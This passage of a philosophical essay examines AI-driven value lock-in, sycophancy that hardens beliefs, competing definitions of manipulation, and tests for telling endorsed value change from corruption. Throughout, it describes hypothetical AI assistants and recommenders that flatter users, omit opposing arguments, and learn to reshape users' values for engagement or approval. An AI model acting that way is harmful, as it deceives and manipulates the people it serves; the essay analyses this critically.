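The left-hand side measures how much confidence returns to the group for each unit it sends out. If this value is above 1, the feedback grows exponentially, while new measurements add information only at a steady rate. Chance errors in the earliest measurements then outweigh everything people observe later. If the value is 1 or less, the group finds the truth. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough to cause lock-in.

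That threshold looks alarmingly low because the system adds up its users' confidence as if their opinions were independent. If it averaged their estimates instead, giving each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), the left-hand side would shrink to λ₂. The group would then go wrong only if people trusted the system more than they trusted themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking works against lock-in. The people in the model also never talk to one another or discover that the system is repeating their own views back to them. The model assumes that there is a correct answer, so an anti-realist would have to explain what a society that converged on the "wrong" values had missed.

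In simulations, Qiu and colleagues replaced the people with 100 copies of a small language model, each with an opinion on a contested topic such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the model, which summarised their opinions. On all four topics, they converged near one end of the scale. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9. But the copies had instructions to trust the authority and received no new evidence about the world. The result shows that language models can behave this way, but people may be more stubborn.

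Data from real users gives the hypothesis mixed support. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations from a website that gave 167,062 people access to GPT models. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward all three times the site switched to a newer version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant.

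They say they do not yet know why the drops occurred. A new version might, for example, attract different tasks. The measure also tracks which concepts people mention, not their opinions of those concepts, so a thousand users who all write about abortion would count as uniform even if they disagreed about it.

### What hardening means for early commitment

If AI mostly hardens values, the danger is that people will change their values too little. Moral progress has often required people to give up firm convictions, and an assistant that supplies reasons to keep them would make this harder. The closing-window argument assumes that present values need protection from AI influence. But by the time people decide which values to commit to, flattery may already have made them far more confident in those values than they have reason to be.

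Suppose Anna is considering a permanent ban on beef, which would gain 1 unit of value if she is right that eating it is wrong and lose 9 if she is mistaken, because nobody could repeal it. At 98% confidence, she expects a gain of about 0.8. At the 60% her evidence supports, she should expect a loss of 3. Flattery has made a reckless commitment look prudent to her without changing her view that eating beef is wrong.

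A supporter of early commitment could answer that hardening makes waiting less attractive, because people in the model of waiting wait in order to learn, and they will learn little from assistants that agree with them. The supporter could add that people might do better to commit before flattery inflates their convictions further. But hardening seems easier to undo than a commitment. A short conversation with a questioning chatbot made attitudes less extreme, and OpenAI began withdrawing its update after three days. A permanent commitment would preserve the inflated convictions even after developers had fixed the assistants.

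### Firm convictions in a changing society

A society can become more divided even if each person's existing values only harden. Suppose half of a town is 60% sure that eating beef is wrong and the other half is 60% sure that it isn't. Everyone consults a flattering assistant three times and makes Anna's mistake, so both halves become about 98% sure. Nobody has changed sides, and average confidence that eating beef is wrong is still 50%, but the gap between the two halves has grown from 20 percentage points to about 95.

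Whether AI makes a society's views converge or diverge may depend on its design. In simulations by Qiu and colleagues, everyone consulted the same authority, and many abandoned their original views before the group settled. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalizing models would only replace one large echo chamber with a small one for each user. People would then become entrenched in different views. Experiments by Rathje and colleagues provide tentative evidence for this, since flattery made attitudes more extreme in a sample with similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans. But nobody has yet followed a whole population long enough to see which pattern prevails.

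Values can also drift across generations even if each person's values stay fixed. If children pick up their first moral leanings from whatever views are popular when they start using an assistant, and flattery then hardens those leanings, they may grow up with firm values unlike their parents'. One person's values could also harden in some areas and drift in others. Anna might become more certain of her views about beef while caring less and less about making peace with her father.

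So supporters of early commitment can accept the evidence on flattery and still fear that values will change for the worse. But polarization would make a good commitment harder to reach. While both halves of the town have doubts, each might accept a constitution that leaves the question of beef open, in case its own answer turns out to be wrong. Once both are 98% sure, each has a reason to make its answer permanent before the other does.

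## What manipulation is, and whether the concept needs moral truth

An assistant that learned to flatter because users like agreement may have no plan to mislead Anna. Whether it still manipulates her depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers dispute. Their disagreement matters to the closing-window argument because anti-realists cannot use that argument if identifying manipulation requires knowing which values are correct.

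Manipulation is usually thought to lie between rational persuasion and coercion. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, so does plenty of harmless influence. Someone who dresses smartly for a job interview is neither reasoning with the interviewer nor coercing her, and few people would call him a manipulator. A good account of manipulation has to explain how it differs from this kind of harmless influence.

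### Influence that bypasses or subverts reason

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) identifies the dominant view as the claim that a manipulator either bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. These are the abilities to revise beliefs logically, to weigh options by one's own beliefs and values, to adjust both in light of new information, and to act on the result. The view works well for extreme cases, such as a dean who hires psychologists to brainwash a professor into working harder. The professor's reasoning plays no part in the change.

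However, most manipulators need their victims to reason. Gorin imagines a presidential candidate who privately doubts that God exists but quotes scripture to attract religious voters. This works only because the voters infer that he is like them. He does not bypass their reasoning, so anyone who holds that manipulation bypasses or subverts reasoning has to say that he subverts it.

Gorin considers several meanings of "subvert". It might mean putting someone in a state of mind that stops her from reasoning properly, as when a reluctant theatregoer triggers his companion's compulsion to go home and check the stove. This definition does not cover a doctor who tries to get a 90-year-old patient to refuse a treatment by telling her that 10% of patients die rather than that 90% survive, because he exploits an existing quirk in her thinking. A wider definition covers his tactic by counting anything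 that stops a person's reasoning from serving her own ends.

This wider definition still fails to cover the case of James, who will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to live. James presents him with the best arguments against God's existence, and Jacques reasons from them to suicide without breaking any rule of logic. To say that James subverted Jacques's reasoning, we would have to hold that reasoning exists to lead people to what they really have reason to do, whatever they currently believe. This version of the view already relies on truths about reasons.

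It also fails, according to Gorin, because manipulators can use good reasons. In Gorin's example, a candidate called Green cares only about global warming, which voters do not want to hear about. She finds out which other policies are popular, argues well for them, wins, and then pursues her unpopular climate policy. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were the right ones, so her voters had good reasons and acted on them. She still seems to have manipulated them. If so, an AI system could manipulate Anna using only sound arguments, and checking its claims for accuracy would not reveal the manipulation.

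### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. The biased writing assistants described earlier fit this definition well, since most participants did not notice the bias. On this definition, manipulation seems to threaten people's control over their own lives because they cannot examine or resist an influence they have not noticed.

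But some manipulation is obvious to its victim. Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, describes a father, Mike, who thinks his daughter Janice should save her money instead of going to Brazil. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels the trip, even though she may know exactly what he is doing. Some philosophers reply that a manipulator must still hide his intentions, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing. Barnhill concludes that manipulators often use secrecy but that manipulation doesn't require it.

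The hidden-influence account would also make it too easy for a company to avoid the charge of manipulation. If a firm told Anna exactly how its app works on her, it would no longer count as manipulating her, even if the app kept changing her as before. This could realistically happen, since Cheng and colleagues found that telling people a flattering reply came from an AI system did not reduce the reply's influence.

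### Influence away from an ideal

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares a manipulator to someone operating a machine with three levers: belief, desire and emotion. Ideally, a person's beliefs are true and she attends to the relevant ones. Her desires match her beliefs about what she has most reason to do, and her emotions suit the situation and draw her attention to what is important in it. On this account, acting manipulatively means trying to move someone away from these ideals.

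This explains why the same technique can be manipulative in one case and innocent in another. Mike manipulates Janice into cancelling her trip if he thinks the guilt he arouses is excessive. But if she has embezzled money and he makes her feel guilty until she returns it, he isn't manipulating her, because he thinks guilt is the right thing for her to feel.

Noggle holds that the influencer's own ideals determine whether influence is manipulative. He wants manipulation to work like lying, in which a person asserts what he himself disbelieves. He adds that people can follow a rule against manipulation only if they can tell when they are breaking it. On this account, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear does not act manipulatively, because he thinks the fear is appropriate. Noggle accepts this and says we can condemn the man for his racism instead. Similarly, if the staff of the beef producers'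 association honestly believe that concern for cattle is sentimental nonsense, they are not manipulating Anna when they set out to destroy her concern. A supporter of the closing-window argument who adopted this account could not count much of the influence they fear as manipulation.

Barnhill thinks the account is nearly right but too broad. If Mike secretly drugs Janice to make her agreeable, he moves her away from ideal settings, but Barnhill would not call it manipulation. She also would not call it manipulation if an adviser talked a president into an unjust war by telling him it would help him win re-election. The adviser encourages excessive self-interest, but he seems to be persuading the president by giving him information. She therefore limits manipulation to direct influence that makes people fall short of the manipulator's ideals in ways that typically harm those people's interests,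 or are likely to in the circumstances. She also excludes lying and simply overpowering someone's will, and admits that the exclusions may look ad hoc.

Gorin objects that Noggle's account leaves out people who manipulate others for their own good. For example, a doctor might exploit the wording of a risk to help a severely depressed patient make the choice she would make if she were well. Noggle's account doesn't count this as manipulation, because the doctor is moving her towards the ideal. Gorin thinks the doctor still manipulates her, although he does nothing wrong.

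### Indifference to reasons

Michael Klenk focuses on how manipulators choose their methods rather than on the victim's state of mind. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he objects that manipulators do not normally aim to make people violate norms of belief or emotion, and that such violations are side effects.

In Klenk's account, a manipulator wants a result and does not care whether his method shows the other person any reason for it. Klenk first called this carelessness in *(Online) Manipulation*, where he described manipulation as sometimes hidden but always careless. He dropped the word in *Rethinking Manipulation* because it suggested someone lazy, when many manipulators plan with great care. He now calls it indifference.

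This account fits Candidate Green well. Her arguments were good, but she would have used bad ones if they had polled better. The account also fits people who share fake news to show which group they belong to, without caring whether it is true.

Like the other accounts, though, Klenk's has trouble with harmless charm. Barnhill's example is asking someone out in a cute, flirtatious way, which need not be manipulative. The suitor smiles because smiling works, and he may never have considered whether it gives the other person a reason to say yes. Klenk could answer that the smile reveals something about what an evening with him would be like, but that answer works less well for a smart suit worn once to an interview, which reveals very little about its wearer.

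Failures like these lead the philosopher Shlomo Cohen to suspect, in *An Elusive Concept* (2025), that no definition will capture manipulation. He thinks influence is more manipulative the more it resembles operating a mechanism, with no sharp boundary. If he is right, future people won't divide neatly into the manipulated and the free, and the closing-window argument has to be about how much manipulation would make their choices untrustworthy.

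### AI systems without intentions

The cooking app that wore down Anna's concern for cattle was built to keep her using it. On Noggle's account, it manipulated her only if it intended to lead her astray. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar program, which tries different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases a chosen behaviour. Such a program could easily end up using tactics we would call manipulation if a person had picked them.

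Someone who thinks manipulation requires intention can say that the program only does something like manipulation, but Anna loses just as much either way. Dropping the requirement altogether would make the definition too broad, since a random glitch that happened to show her the same posts would also be manipulative. Another option is to hold the designers responsible for not taking enough care. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate others through recklessness about how they get their way, and designers can be reckless. But even careful designers may fail to foresee what a system will learn to do.

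Klenk's account adapts better, provided that we don't treat indifference as an attitude. Software has no concern for reasons, but neither does a thermostat, so it is more useful to ask what explains the system's choice of method. The app promoted Anna's roasts because they kept her online, regardless of whether they gave her any reason to think differently about cattle.

This test may count too much as manipulation. Suppose developers train an assistant purely on users' approval, and it gives accurate answers only because users happen to approve of them. It is then as indifferent to reasons as Green was, so by this test it would be manipulating people even when it told them the truth. Gorin's examples suggest that this could be correct. But if every such assistant counts as manipulative, the test gives users little help in deciding which ones to avoid.

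### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that a definition of manipulation might include, rather than choosing one definition. The paper focuses on systems that manipulate people even though no human wanted them to.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward during training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. For the cooking app, one arrow runs from the app's choice of posts to Anna's tastes, and another runs from her tastes to the time she spends on the app, which is its reward. Because this path from action to reward runs through her tastes, the app has an incentive to change them. The incentive matters more if developers train the app to maximize her use over a year than if they train it to get the next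 click, because tastes take time to change.

Training on human approval gives a chatbot an incentive to win approval by any means, including by sounding confident when it is wrong. But a chatbot might also manipulate people without any incentive to influence them, by imitating manipulative characters in the novels it learned from. Inspecting the goal that developers set is therefore not enough to rule out manipulation.

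For Carroll and colleagues, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour will affect some objective. This definition does not require consciousness. One sign of intent would be that the system adapts when circumstances change. If Anna's friends lose interest in roasts and the app starts promoting whatever else keeps her online, its steering is unlikely to be an accident. Intent is harder to establish in a chatbot, because researchers cannot easily tell what it predicts or is trying to achieve.

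Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Anna knows that the app chooses which posts she sees, but not that it has learned to reward her for roasts, and the designers may not know this either. She can read every word a chatbot writes without knowing why it chose those words. Asking users whether they noticed is unreliable, partly because the question may prompt them to say yes.

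Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Janice is a counterexample. She may see through her father and resent what he is doing, but he has not coerced her, which by their definition would mean leaving her only one acceptable option.

Harm raises a different difficulty. On one definition they discuss, an action harms Anna if she would have been better off without it. To apply this to the app, we have to decide what she would have done instead, such as using a rival app or none at all, and whether losing her concern for cattle left her worse off. If a chatbot talked her father out of eating beef, he and Anna might agree on every fact about the conversation and still disagree about whether it had harmed him.

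Some researchers treat all intentional influence as manipulation, which avoids having to judge which kinds count. But that definition would include a program that selects mathematics exercises to change what students believe, even if a student asked for it. Whether a system has an incentive to influence people, intends to, or does so covertly is a question of fact, even if it is hard to answer. Any definition that includes harm also needs a standard of value to determine what is harmful.

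### MacIntyre's argument against emotivism

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that emotivists cannot distinguish manipulation from honest moral argument. Emotivism is a form of anti-realism which holds that moral judgments express the speaker's attitudes and serve to influence other people's. Charles Stevenson, who developed the view in detail in the 1930s and 1940s, held that "this is good" means roughly "I approve of this; do so as well".

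Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. If Anna and her father disagree about whether cattle feel pain, evidence may settle the matter. If they agree on all the facts and still feel differently about eating beef, they can only try to change each other's attitudes through what Stevenson called persuasion, which relies on the emotional force of words, tone and metaphor. He allowed that people also give factual reasons for moral judgments. But on his account, a fact counts as a reason because the speaker expects it to change the listener's attitude, so its connection to the judgment is psychological rather than logical.

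MacIntyre concluded that emotivism involves "the obliteration of any genuine distinction between manipulative and non-manipulative social relations". He drew on Kant's contrast between treating people as ends and treating them as means. If I treat Anna as an end, I offer her what I take to be good reasons and let her assess them by standards that are not merely mine, rather than using whatever will influence her. MacIntyre argued that, for an emotivist, ethics has no such impersonal standards, so all moral discussion is an attempt to align other people's attitudes with one's own.

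Stevenson could reply that showing Anna a study of pain in cattle is different from sneering at her, and that we don't need moral truth to tell the two apart. MacIntyre could grant this and ask why the difference matters. An emotivist who says that studies are better than sneers is expressing another attitude, which a manipulator need not share. Gorin's examples also make it seem doubtful that we can separate honesty from manipulation by asking whether someone used evidence or emotion.

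Knowing the moral truth would not by itself be enough to identify manipulation either. Suppose that eating beef is wrong, and that a charity uses carefully timed rewards to condition people into feeling disgusted by it. The charity manipulates them into a correct moral view. Noggle's sincere racist, by contrast, spreads a false view without manipulating anyone, if Noggle is right. MacIntyre's contrast depends on a standard for good reasons rather than for correct values, and anti-realists have several possible sources for such a standard.

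### The person's own ideals

An anti-realist could adopt Noggle's account but use the ideals of the person being influenced. Noggle rejected this version partly because an influencer may not know what those ideals are. That objection is weaker for an assistant that has talked with Anna every day for years. If she believes that popularity should not affect her view of cattle, then the app manipulated her by making popularity affect it, and this is a fact about Anna that involves no moral truth.

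The difficulty arises when she applies her ideals to her deepest concerns. She wants to attend to what is relevant, and when she chooses a restaurant, her concern for cattle determines which facts are relevant. But when she asks whether to keep that concern, she can't use it to determine what is relevant without assuming the answer. Either there is a truth about which considerations are relevant to what she should care about, or their relevance ultimately depends on how she happens to think. An anti-realist can accept the second possibility, but then James did not manipulate Jacques, because Jacques reasoned by his own standards throughout.

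Influence can also change a person's ideals. Suppose the app gradually persuades Anna that popularity is a good guide to ethics. Her loss of concern then violates none of her ideals. We could judge the change by the ideals she had before she joined, but a statistics course that improved her idea of good evidence might fail that test too. We could instead judge each change by the ideals she held just before it. This would allow the statistics course, but it would also allow the series of small changes that Dearnaley fears, since each one could pass the test.

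### Shared norms of reasoning

Another source is the norms of reasoning that nearly everyone accepts, whatever their morals. People should not contradict themselves, choose differently because a doctor words the same risk differently, or count one source's opinion three times. We can use these norms to explain what went wrong when Anna's flattering assistant made her almost certain about beef, without deciding whether cattle matter morally.

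But if the norms are correct, there are truths about what people have reason to believe. An anti-realist about morality can accept such truths, but needs to explain why claims about what we ought to believe can be true independently of anyone's attitudes if claims about what we ought to do cannot. If the norms are merely popular, they offer no protection against a system that changes what is popular. For example, if AI assistants taught everyone in a society to treat agreement as proof, people there would have no shared norm by which to object.

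The norms also permit too much. Someone can stop caring about animals without contradicting herself or misjudging any evidence. Anna at first violates Noggle's ideal for desire, because she wants to post roasts while believing that she has better reason not to. Once she loses that belief, her desires and beliefs match again, so she no longer violates the norm even though the manipulation has succeeded.

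### Consent to the process

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) suggests asking people whether they want their preferences changed. If a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's preferences, it could ask her permission first, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and would presumably welcome a system that brought this about. This explains why the mathematics program is not manipulating a student who asked for its help.

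Consent cannot be all that separates legitimate influence from manipulation, because people often influence one another legitimately without it. Janice, for example, never agreed to let her father lecture her about embezzlement. For Anna's consent to be valid, she needs to know the important facts about the process, which an anti-realist can define as the facts that would affect her decision. But her consent is also invalid if someone manipulated her into giving it, so a definition of manipulation based on consent needs another account of manipulation to determine which consent is valid. The obvious candidates are accounts based on her own ideals or on shared norms, and their problems would carry over to the definition based on consent.

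Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could circumvent their proposal by changing a user's meta-preferences first. The app might teach Anna to like having her tastes follow the crowd, then ask whether she would like to care less about cattle. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they do not know how easily a recommender could change them. Requiring consent to changes in meta-preferences would only repeat the problem, since the app could also influence her attitude to those changes.

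A realist seems better placed to stop this regress, because they can judge Anna's earlier and later standards against truths about what she has reason to care about. An anti-realist can sincerely favor the earlier standard, but someone else can just as sincerely favor the later one. The realist still has to find out which standard is better, though, and the people trying to find out will have used the same apps as Anna, which may have changed their standards too.

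## How to tell endorsed change from corruption

Accounts of manipulation focus on what the influencer did, but the closing-window argument depends on what happened to the person influenced. A manipulator may push someone towards values she would have reached on her own, and a painkiller may ruin a man's values without anyone manipulating him. Supporters of the argument need a standard for calling a change corruption, one that the person influenced has reason to trust. Philosophers and AI researchers have suggested several standards, which give conflicting answers even about ordinary lives.

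### Six changes in values

The differences show up when each standard has to judge the same people:

- The convert is an atheist who suspects that his grandmother's faith contained something he had missed. He reads believers and their critics for two years and ends up wanting above all to serve God, a prospect that would have dismayed him at the start.
- The pupil goes to school at six because the law requires it, though she would rather stay on the farm. By eighteen she cares about science for its own sake.
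- The addict takes painkillers after an operation. A year later he cares more about the drug than about his daughter, and he has no wish to stop.
- The recruit goes to a meditation weekend and stays with the group for three years. Its leaders limit her sleep, read her letters and punish doubt. She is happy and devoted to them, and when a former member explains their methods, she is grateful that they used them.
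- The parent likes her free evenings and has a child mainly because her partner wants one. She comes to care about the child more than anything else.
- Anna discusses farming with an AI assistant every week for a year. Everything it tells her is true, but it picks only arguments in favour of raising cattle and doesn't mention that it is leaving out the rest. She stops caring about cattle.

A good standard should presumably accept the changes in the convert, the pupil and the parent, and reject those in the addict and the recruit. Anna's case is much less clear.

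### Approval before and after

One possible test is whether the person, before the change began, would have approved of coming to hold the new values. This test would protect Anna, but it would also block most growth. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines someone who prefers his friends and his volunteering to raising a child. He knows that he would prefer the child if he adopted one, but he does not now endorse the preferences he would come to have. Under this test, his love for an adopted child could never be fully his own.

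The earlier self may also be too ignorant to judge. Parenthood is the philosopher L. A. Paul's main example of a transformative experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that nobody can anticipate what parenthood will be like, and that it often reshapes a person's core preferences. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) describes a possible way round this. Someone might choose parenthood because well-informed people tell her that she will come to value it, rather than because they value it themselves. But the group's members could tell the recruit, just as truthfully, that she will come to love life with them.

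The opposite test counts a change as endorsed if the person is glad of her new values once she has them. All six people pass this test, including the addict and the recruit. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the "nudge" (a change in how choices are presented that leaves every option open), proposed a stricter version. Under their version, a nudge is acceptable if the person is happy with it "as judged by themselves", even after learning how it worked.

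Pettigrew tests this on a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make a reluctant man adopt. The man comes to love the child and, when he learns what the government did, is glad of it. Cardiff University's *Nudging for Changing Selves* adds that nudges are supposed to help people reach their own ends, but this one gave him new ends. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) point out that people facing life-changing choices might be happy whichever way they choose. Later approval would then count in favor of both a government that pushed people into parenthood and one that pushed them away from it.

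For choices of this kind, Pettigrew favours a compromise between selves, using a weighted average of how much a person's past, present and future selves value each outcome. Suppose the parent rates her present life at 7 out of 10 and life with a child at 4, but would rate life with a child at 9 once she had one. If *w* is the weight on her present self and 1 − *w* is the weight on her future self, having the child scores 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*), which exceeds 7 when *w* is below 0.4. Suppose the recruit rates her old life at 7 and life in the group at 1, but would rate life in the group at 10 after three years there. Joining scores higher than her old life when *w* is below a third. With a weight of 0.3, both having the child and joining the group therefore come out ahead, and the more thoroughly the group converts its members, the higher joining scores. The recruit could avoid this by giving less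 weight to a future self whose values the group had corrupted, but she would first need a way to identify the corruption.

### Tests of the process

The history of a change may be a better guide than approval at one moment. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, proposes a historical test, which Mele (1993) quotes in full in *History and Personal Autonomy*. Under his test, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to that process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Minimal rationality requires only that her beliefs not openly contradict one another and that her preferences not be circular.

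Roughly, then, a change is endorsed if the person would not object on learning how it came about, provided that she could think properly when she learned it. The recruit shows why that condition matters. Christman warns that conditioning can be so severe that a person still identifies with a desire after discovering its source. His requirement about reflection excludes such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* similarly state that endorsement does not count under conditions that effectively prevent reflection.

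It is hard to say which influences inhibit reflection. Lack of sleep does, but it is also a normal part of having a new baby. We can't just rule out certain methods either. Christman argues that for any process supposed to destroy autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants it to shape her choices. A monk, for example, may freely choose isolation and broken sleep because he wants them to change him.

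A test based on meta-preferences can accommodate the monk. It counts a change as endorsed if it came about in a way that fits the preferences the person already had about how her preferences should change. Franklin and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that hidden influence is wrong because people cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. On this basis, they accept learning and deliberate work on one's character, and reject induced addiction.

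Unlike earlier approval, the meta-preference test allows people to arrive at values they did not foresee. The convert did not want to become devout, but he was willing to let two years of reading change his mind. Anna's change fails the test, because she would have wanted to hear both sides. The test is less useful for the pupil, who at six had no settled preferences about how her preferences should form. It also gives bad meta-preferences too much weight. A bigot may want never to be influenced by foreigners, and if a friendship with one ends his bigotry, that change is corruption under the test.

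The philosopher Agnes Callard uses the term "aspiration" for working towards a value that one only partly grasps. Someone who finds jazz dull, but suspects she is missing something valuable, might spend weeks listening carefully until she loves it. She could not fully state her reason at the start, because she would need to love jazz already to understand that reason fully. If aspiration is used as a test, a change counts as endorsed when it results from the person's own effort to grasp the value.

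Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, uses Callard's account to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes in values. She judges legitimacy by how a change came about, not by whether the new values are good. She asks how far the person determined the process and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. A man who cultivates a taste for jazz largely determines the process and can change its course. A woman whom a cult has drugged and pressured into loving jazz ends up with the same taste but had little control over acquiring it. Ammann places someone whose enthusiasm began with a recommender system's videos somewhere between the two.

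Her criterion has drawbacks, which she accepts. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could back out. It also fits poorly with the case of the parent, who had little idea what she would come to value and could not undo the change once the child was born. People sometimes have good reason to enter a process they cannot stop halfway.

Under the last candidate test, a change is endorsed if the person would have reached the same values anyway through good deliberation, with accurate information, enough time and no pressure. Someone has to decide what makes deliberation good, which is the usual difficulty with idealized values. A change can also pass this test even if it was brought about by bad methods. If the group had used the same treatment to make the recruit care about the homeless, she might well have come to care about them through good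 deliberation anyway, in which case the change would count as endorsed despite the sleepless nights.

The test can also be too strict. No amount of thought would have made the parent love a child who did not yet exist, and the pupil could hardly have deliberated well about science without her schooling. Ashton and Franklin make a similar objection to software that compares a user with how she would have developed without it, because she may welcome a change that only the software could have brought about.

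### The verdicts

| Case | Earlier approval | Later approval | Christman's test | Meta-preferences | Aspiration | Good deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert | fails | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Pupil | unclear | passes | unclear | unclear | fails | unclear |
| Addict | fails | passes | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Recruit | fails | passes | fails | fails | fails | fails |
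| Parent | fails | passes | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Anna | fails | passes | unclear | fails | fails | unclear |

Everyone passes the test of later approval and clearly no one passes the test of earlier approval, so neither test separates growth from brainwashing. The four other tests all give the same result for the convert, the addict and the recruit, but they give conflicting results for the pupil and the parent, whose changes in values are among the most ordinary.

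Some verdicts depend on the details of the stories. Frankfurt's addict, who hates his craving, would fail the later-approval test. A recruit who joined because she wanted a teacher to take over her judgement would pass the meta-preference test. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) counts the apostle Paul's epiphany on the road to Damascus as a likely transformative experience. Paul would fail the aspiration test that the studious convert passes, because he was not working towards Christianity before the epiphany.

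Christman's test comes closest to the expected answers and gets none wrong, but it does not settle the two cases in which someone else chose what the person would learn. For the pupil, the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* suggests a reason for leniency: people need not be the ultimate source of their values if they can assess them critically. A decent school teaches her to do that, and she can later assess the school in the same way.

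The same reasoning does not justify what Anna's assistant did. She could assess each true argument it gave her, but it left out the best arguments for the value she was losing, so she could not weigh them. Whether she would have resisted also depends on when she found out. In January she would have demanded the missing arguments, but by December she might shrug and say that everything she heard was true.

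### The regress

Anna's shrug shows that any test relying on her judgement is open to the same regress as consent. Suppose she applies the meta-preference test in December and finds that she doesn't mind having heard only one side. A year of one-sided argument may have lowered her standards for a fair discussion as well as changed her view of cattle. The test is supposed to use her meta-preferences from before the year began, but she now thinks those were fussy. To decide whether her old or new standards are right, she needs a further preference about how her standards should change, and the assistant may have altered that too.

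A person who checks each judgement against a higher one could go on forever without reaching a verdict. If she stops somewhere, she has to say why that judgement deserves trust when the ones below it did not. Pettigrew observes that second-order preferences often change along with the first-order preferences they are supposed to assess. He also asks why second-order preferences should take priority. When the two conflict, a person could restore harmony by changing either.

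Frankfurt's account faced the same worry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he first appealed to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance. Such satisfaction explains why people in fact stop questioning their motives, but the recruit and Anna are satisfied too, so it can't distinguish endorsed change from corruption.

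Anna might instead let her judgements support one another, and trust the whole set if it is coherent. Christman replies that a manipulator can produce a coherent set. A brainwashed person may go on to build her life around her brainwashers' directives, so that even her life history is consistent with them.

Christman's own test is meant to avoid the regress by not requiring approval. The recruit's present opinion cannot change whether the leaders kept her awake or whether this dulled her thinking. So corruption can be defined without a regress, even if every judge is compromised. But somebody still has to establish what happened and decide what counts as dulled thinking, and a person with altered standards may do this badly. Christman considers settling the matter by requiring that the person have objectively good reasons for her desire, but he rejects this because it would detach autonomy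 from the judgements of actual people, and so from self-government.

Because of the regress, no test can be guaranteed to work, but that alone is no reason to give up on testing, since the same is true of all judgements. Someone who distrusts her bathroom scales can check them against another pair without first proving that the second pair is perfect, as long as whatever broke the first pair did not also break the second. Similarly, Anna needs to find a check that the assistant has not influenced.

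### Combined tests, records and witnesses

Combining the tests is of limited help. None of the cases clearly passes all six, but all of them clearly pass at least one. A sensible rule might ignore the two tests of approval and require most of the others. But adding tests reduces error only if they go wrong for different reasons. Suppose a corrupt change has a 20% chance of passing each of three tests. If the tests' errors were independent, it would pass all three only 0.8% of the time. But if, in 15% of corrupt changes, the manipulator has altered a judgement on which all three tests rely, so that they all go wrong together, corrupt changes would pass all three about 15% of the time, which is little better than using one test.

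Records do better, because later influences on Anna cannot change them if she stores them safely. In January, she could write down what she cares about, why, and which ways of changing her mind she would accept. Deciding how to use the record is harder. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) raises this problem for people with dementia who have lost some of their former values. We do not ordinarily use people's past values to judge what is good for them now, and it is unclear whether dementia should be an exception. If Anna's January values could override her December ones, the record would become the test of earlier approval and block growth.

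Anna's January standard is more useful if it describes acceptable ways for her views to change. If she wrote that only a discussion with both sides represented should change her mind about animals, anyone can check the log of her conversations against that. In December, Anna may still dismiss the standard as naive, but she can't believe she never held it.

Such a record also restricts a person less than an early commitment does. Pettigrew notes that when people bind their future selves, they remove options those selves would have chosen, which arguably reduces the later selves' autonomy. A record removes no options, but it can still narrow a person's attention. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which an explicit measure of a value crowds out whatever the measure misses, as grades can crowd out curiosity. If Anna rereads a list of her values every month,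 she may find it harder to notice something worth caring about that is not on it.

Outside witnesses can notice things that aren't in the records. The recruit's sister, who has never met the leaders, can see that she no longer phones her friends. But witnesses also have their own values, so Anna's vegetarian friends will probably call her change corruption, while her father will call it good sense. Their opinions are more useful about the process than about the result, and most useful when they go against what the witness would like to be true. If her father reads the log and admits that the assistant gave her only his side, his admission is strong evidence because he would prefer to believe otherwise.

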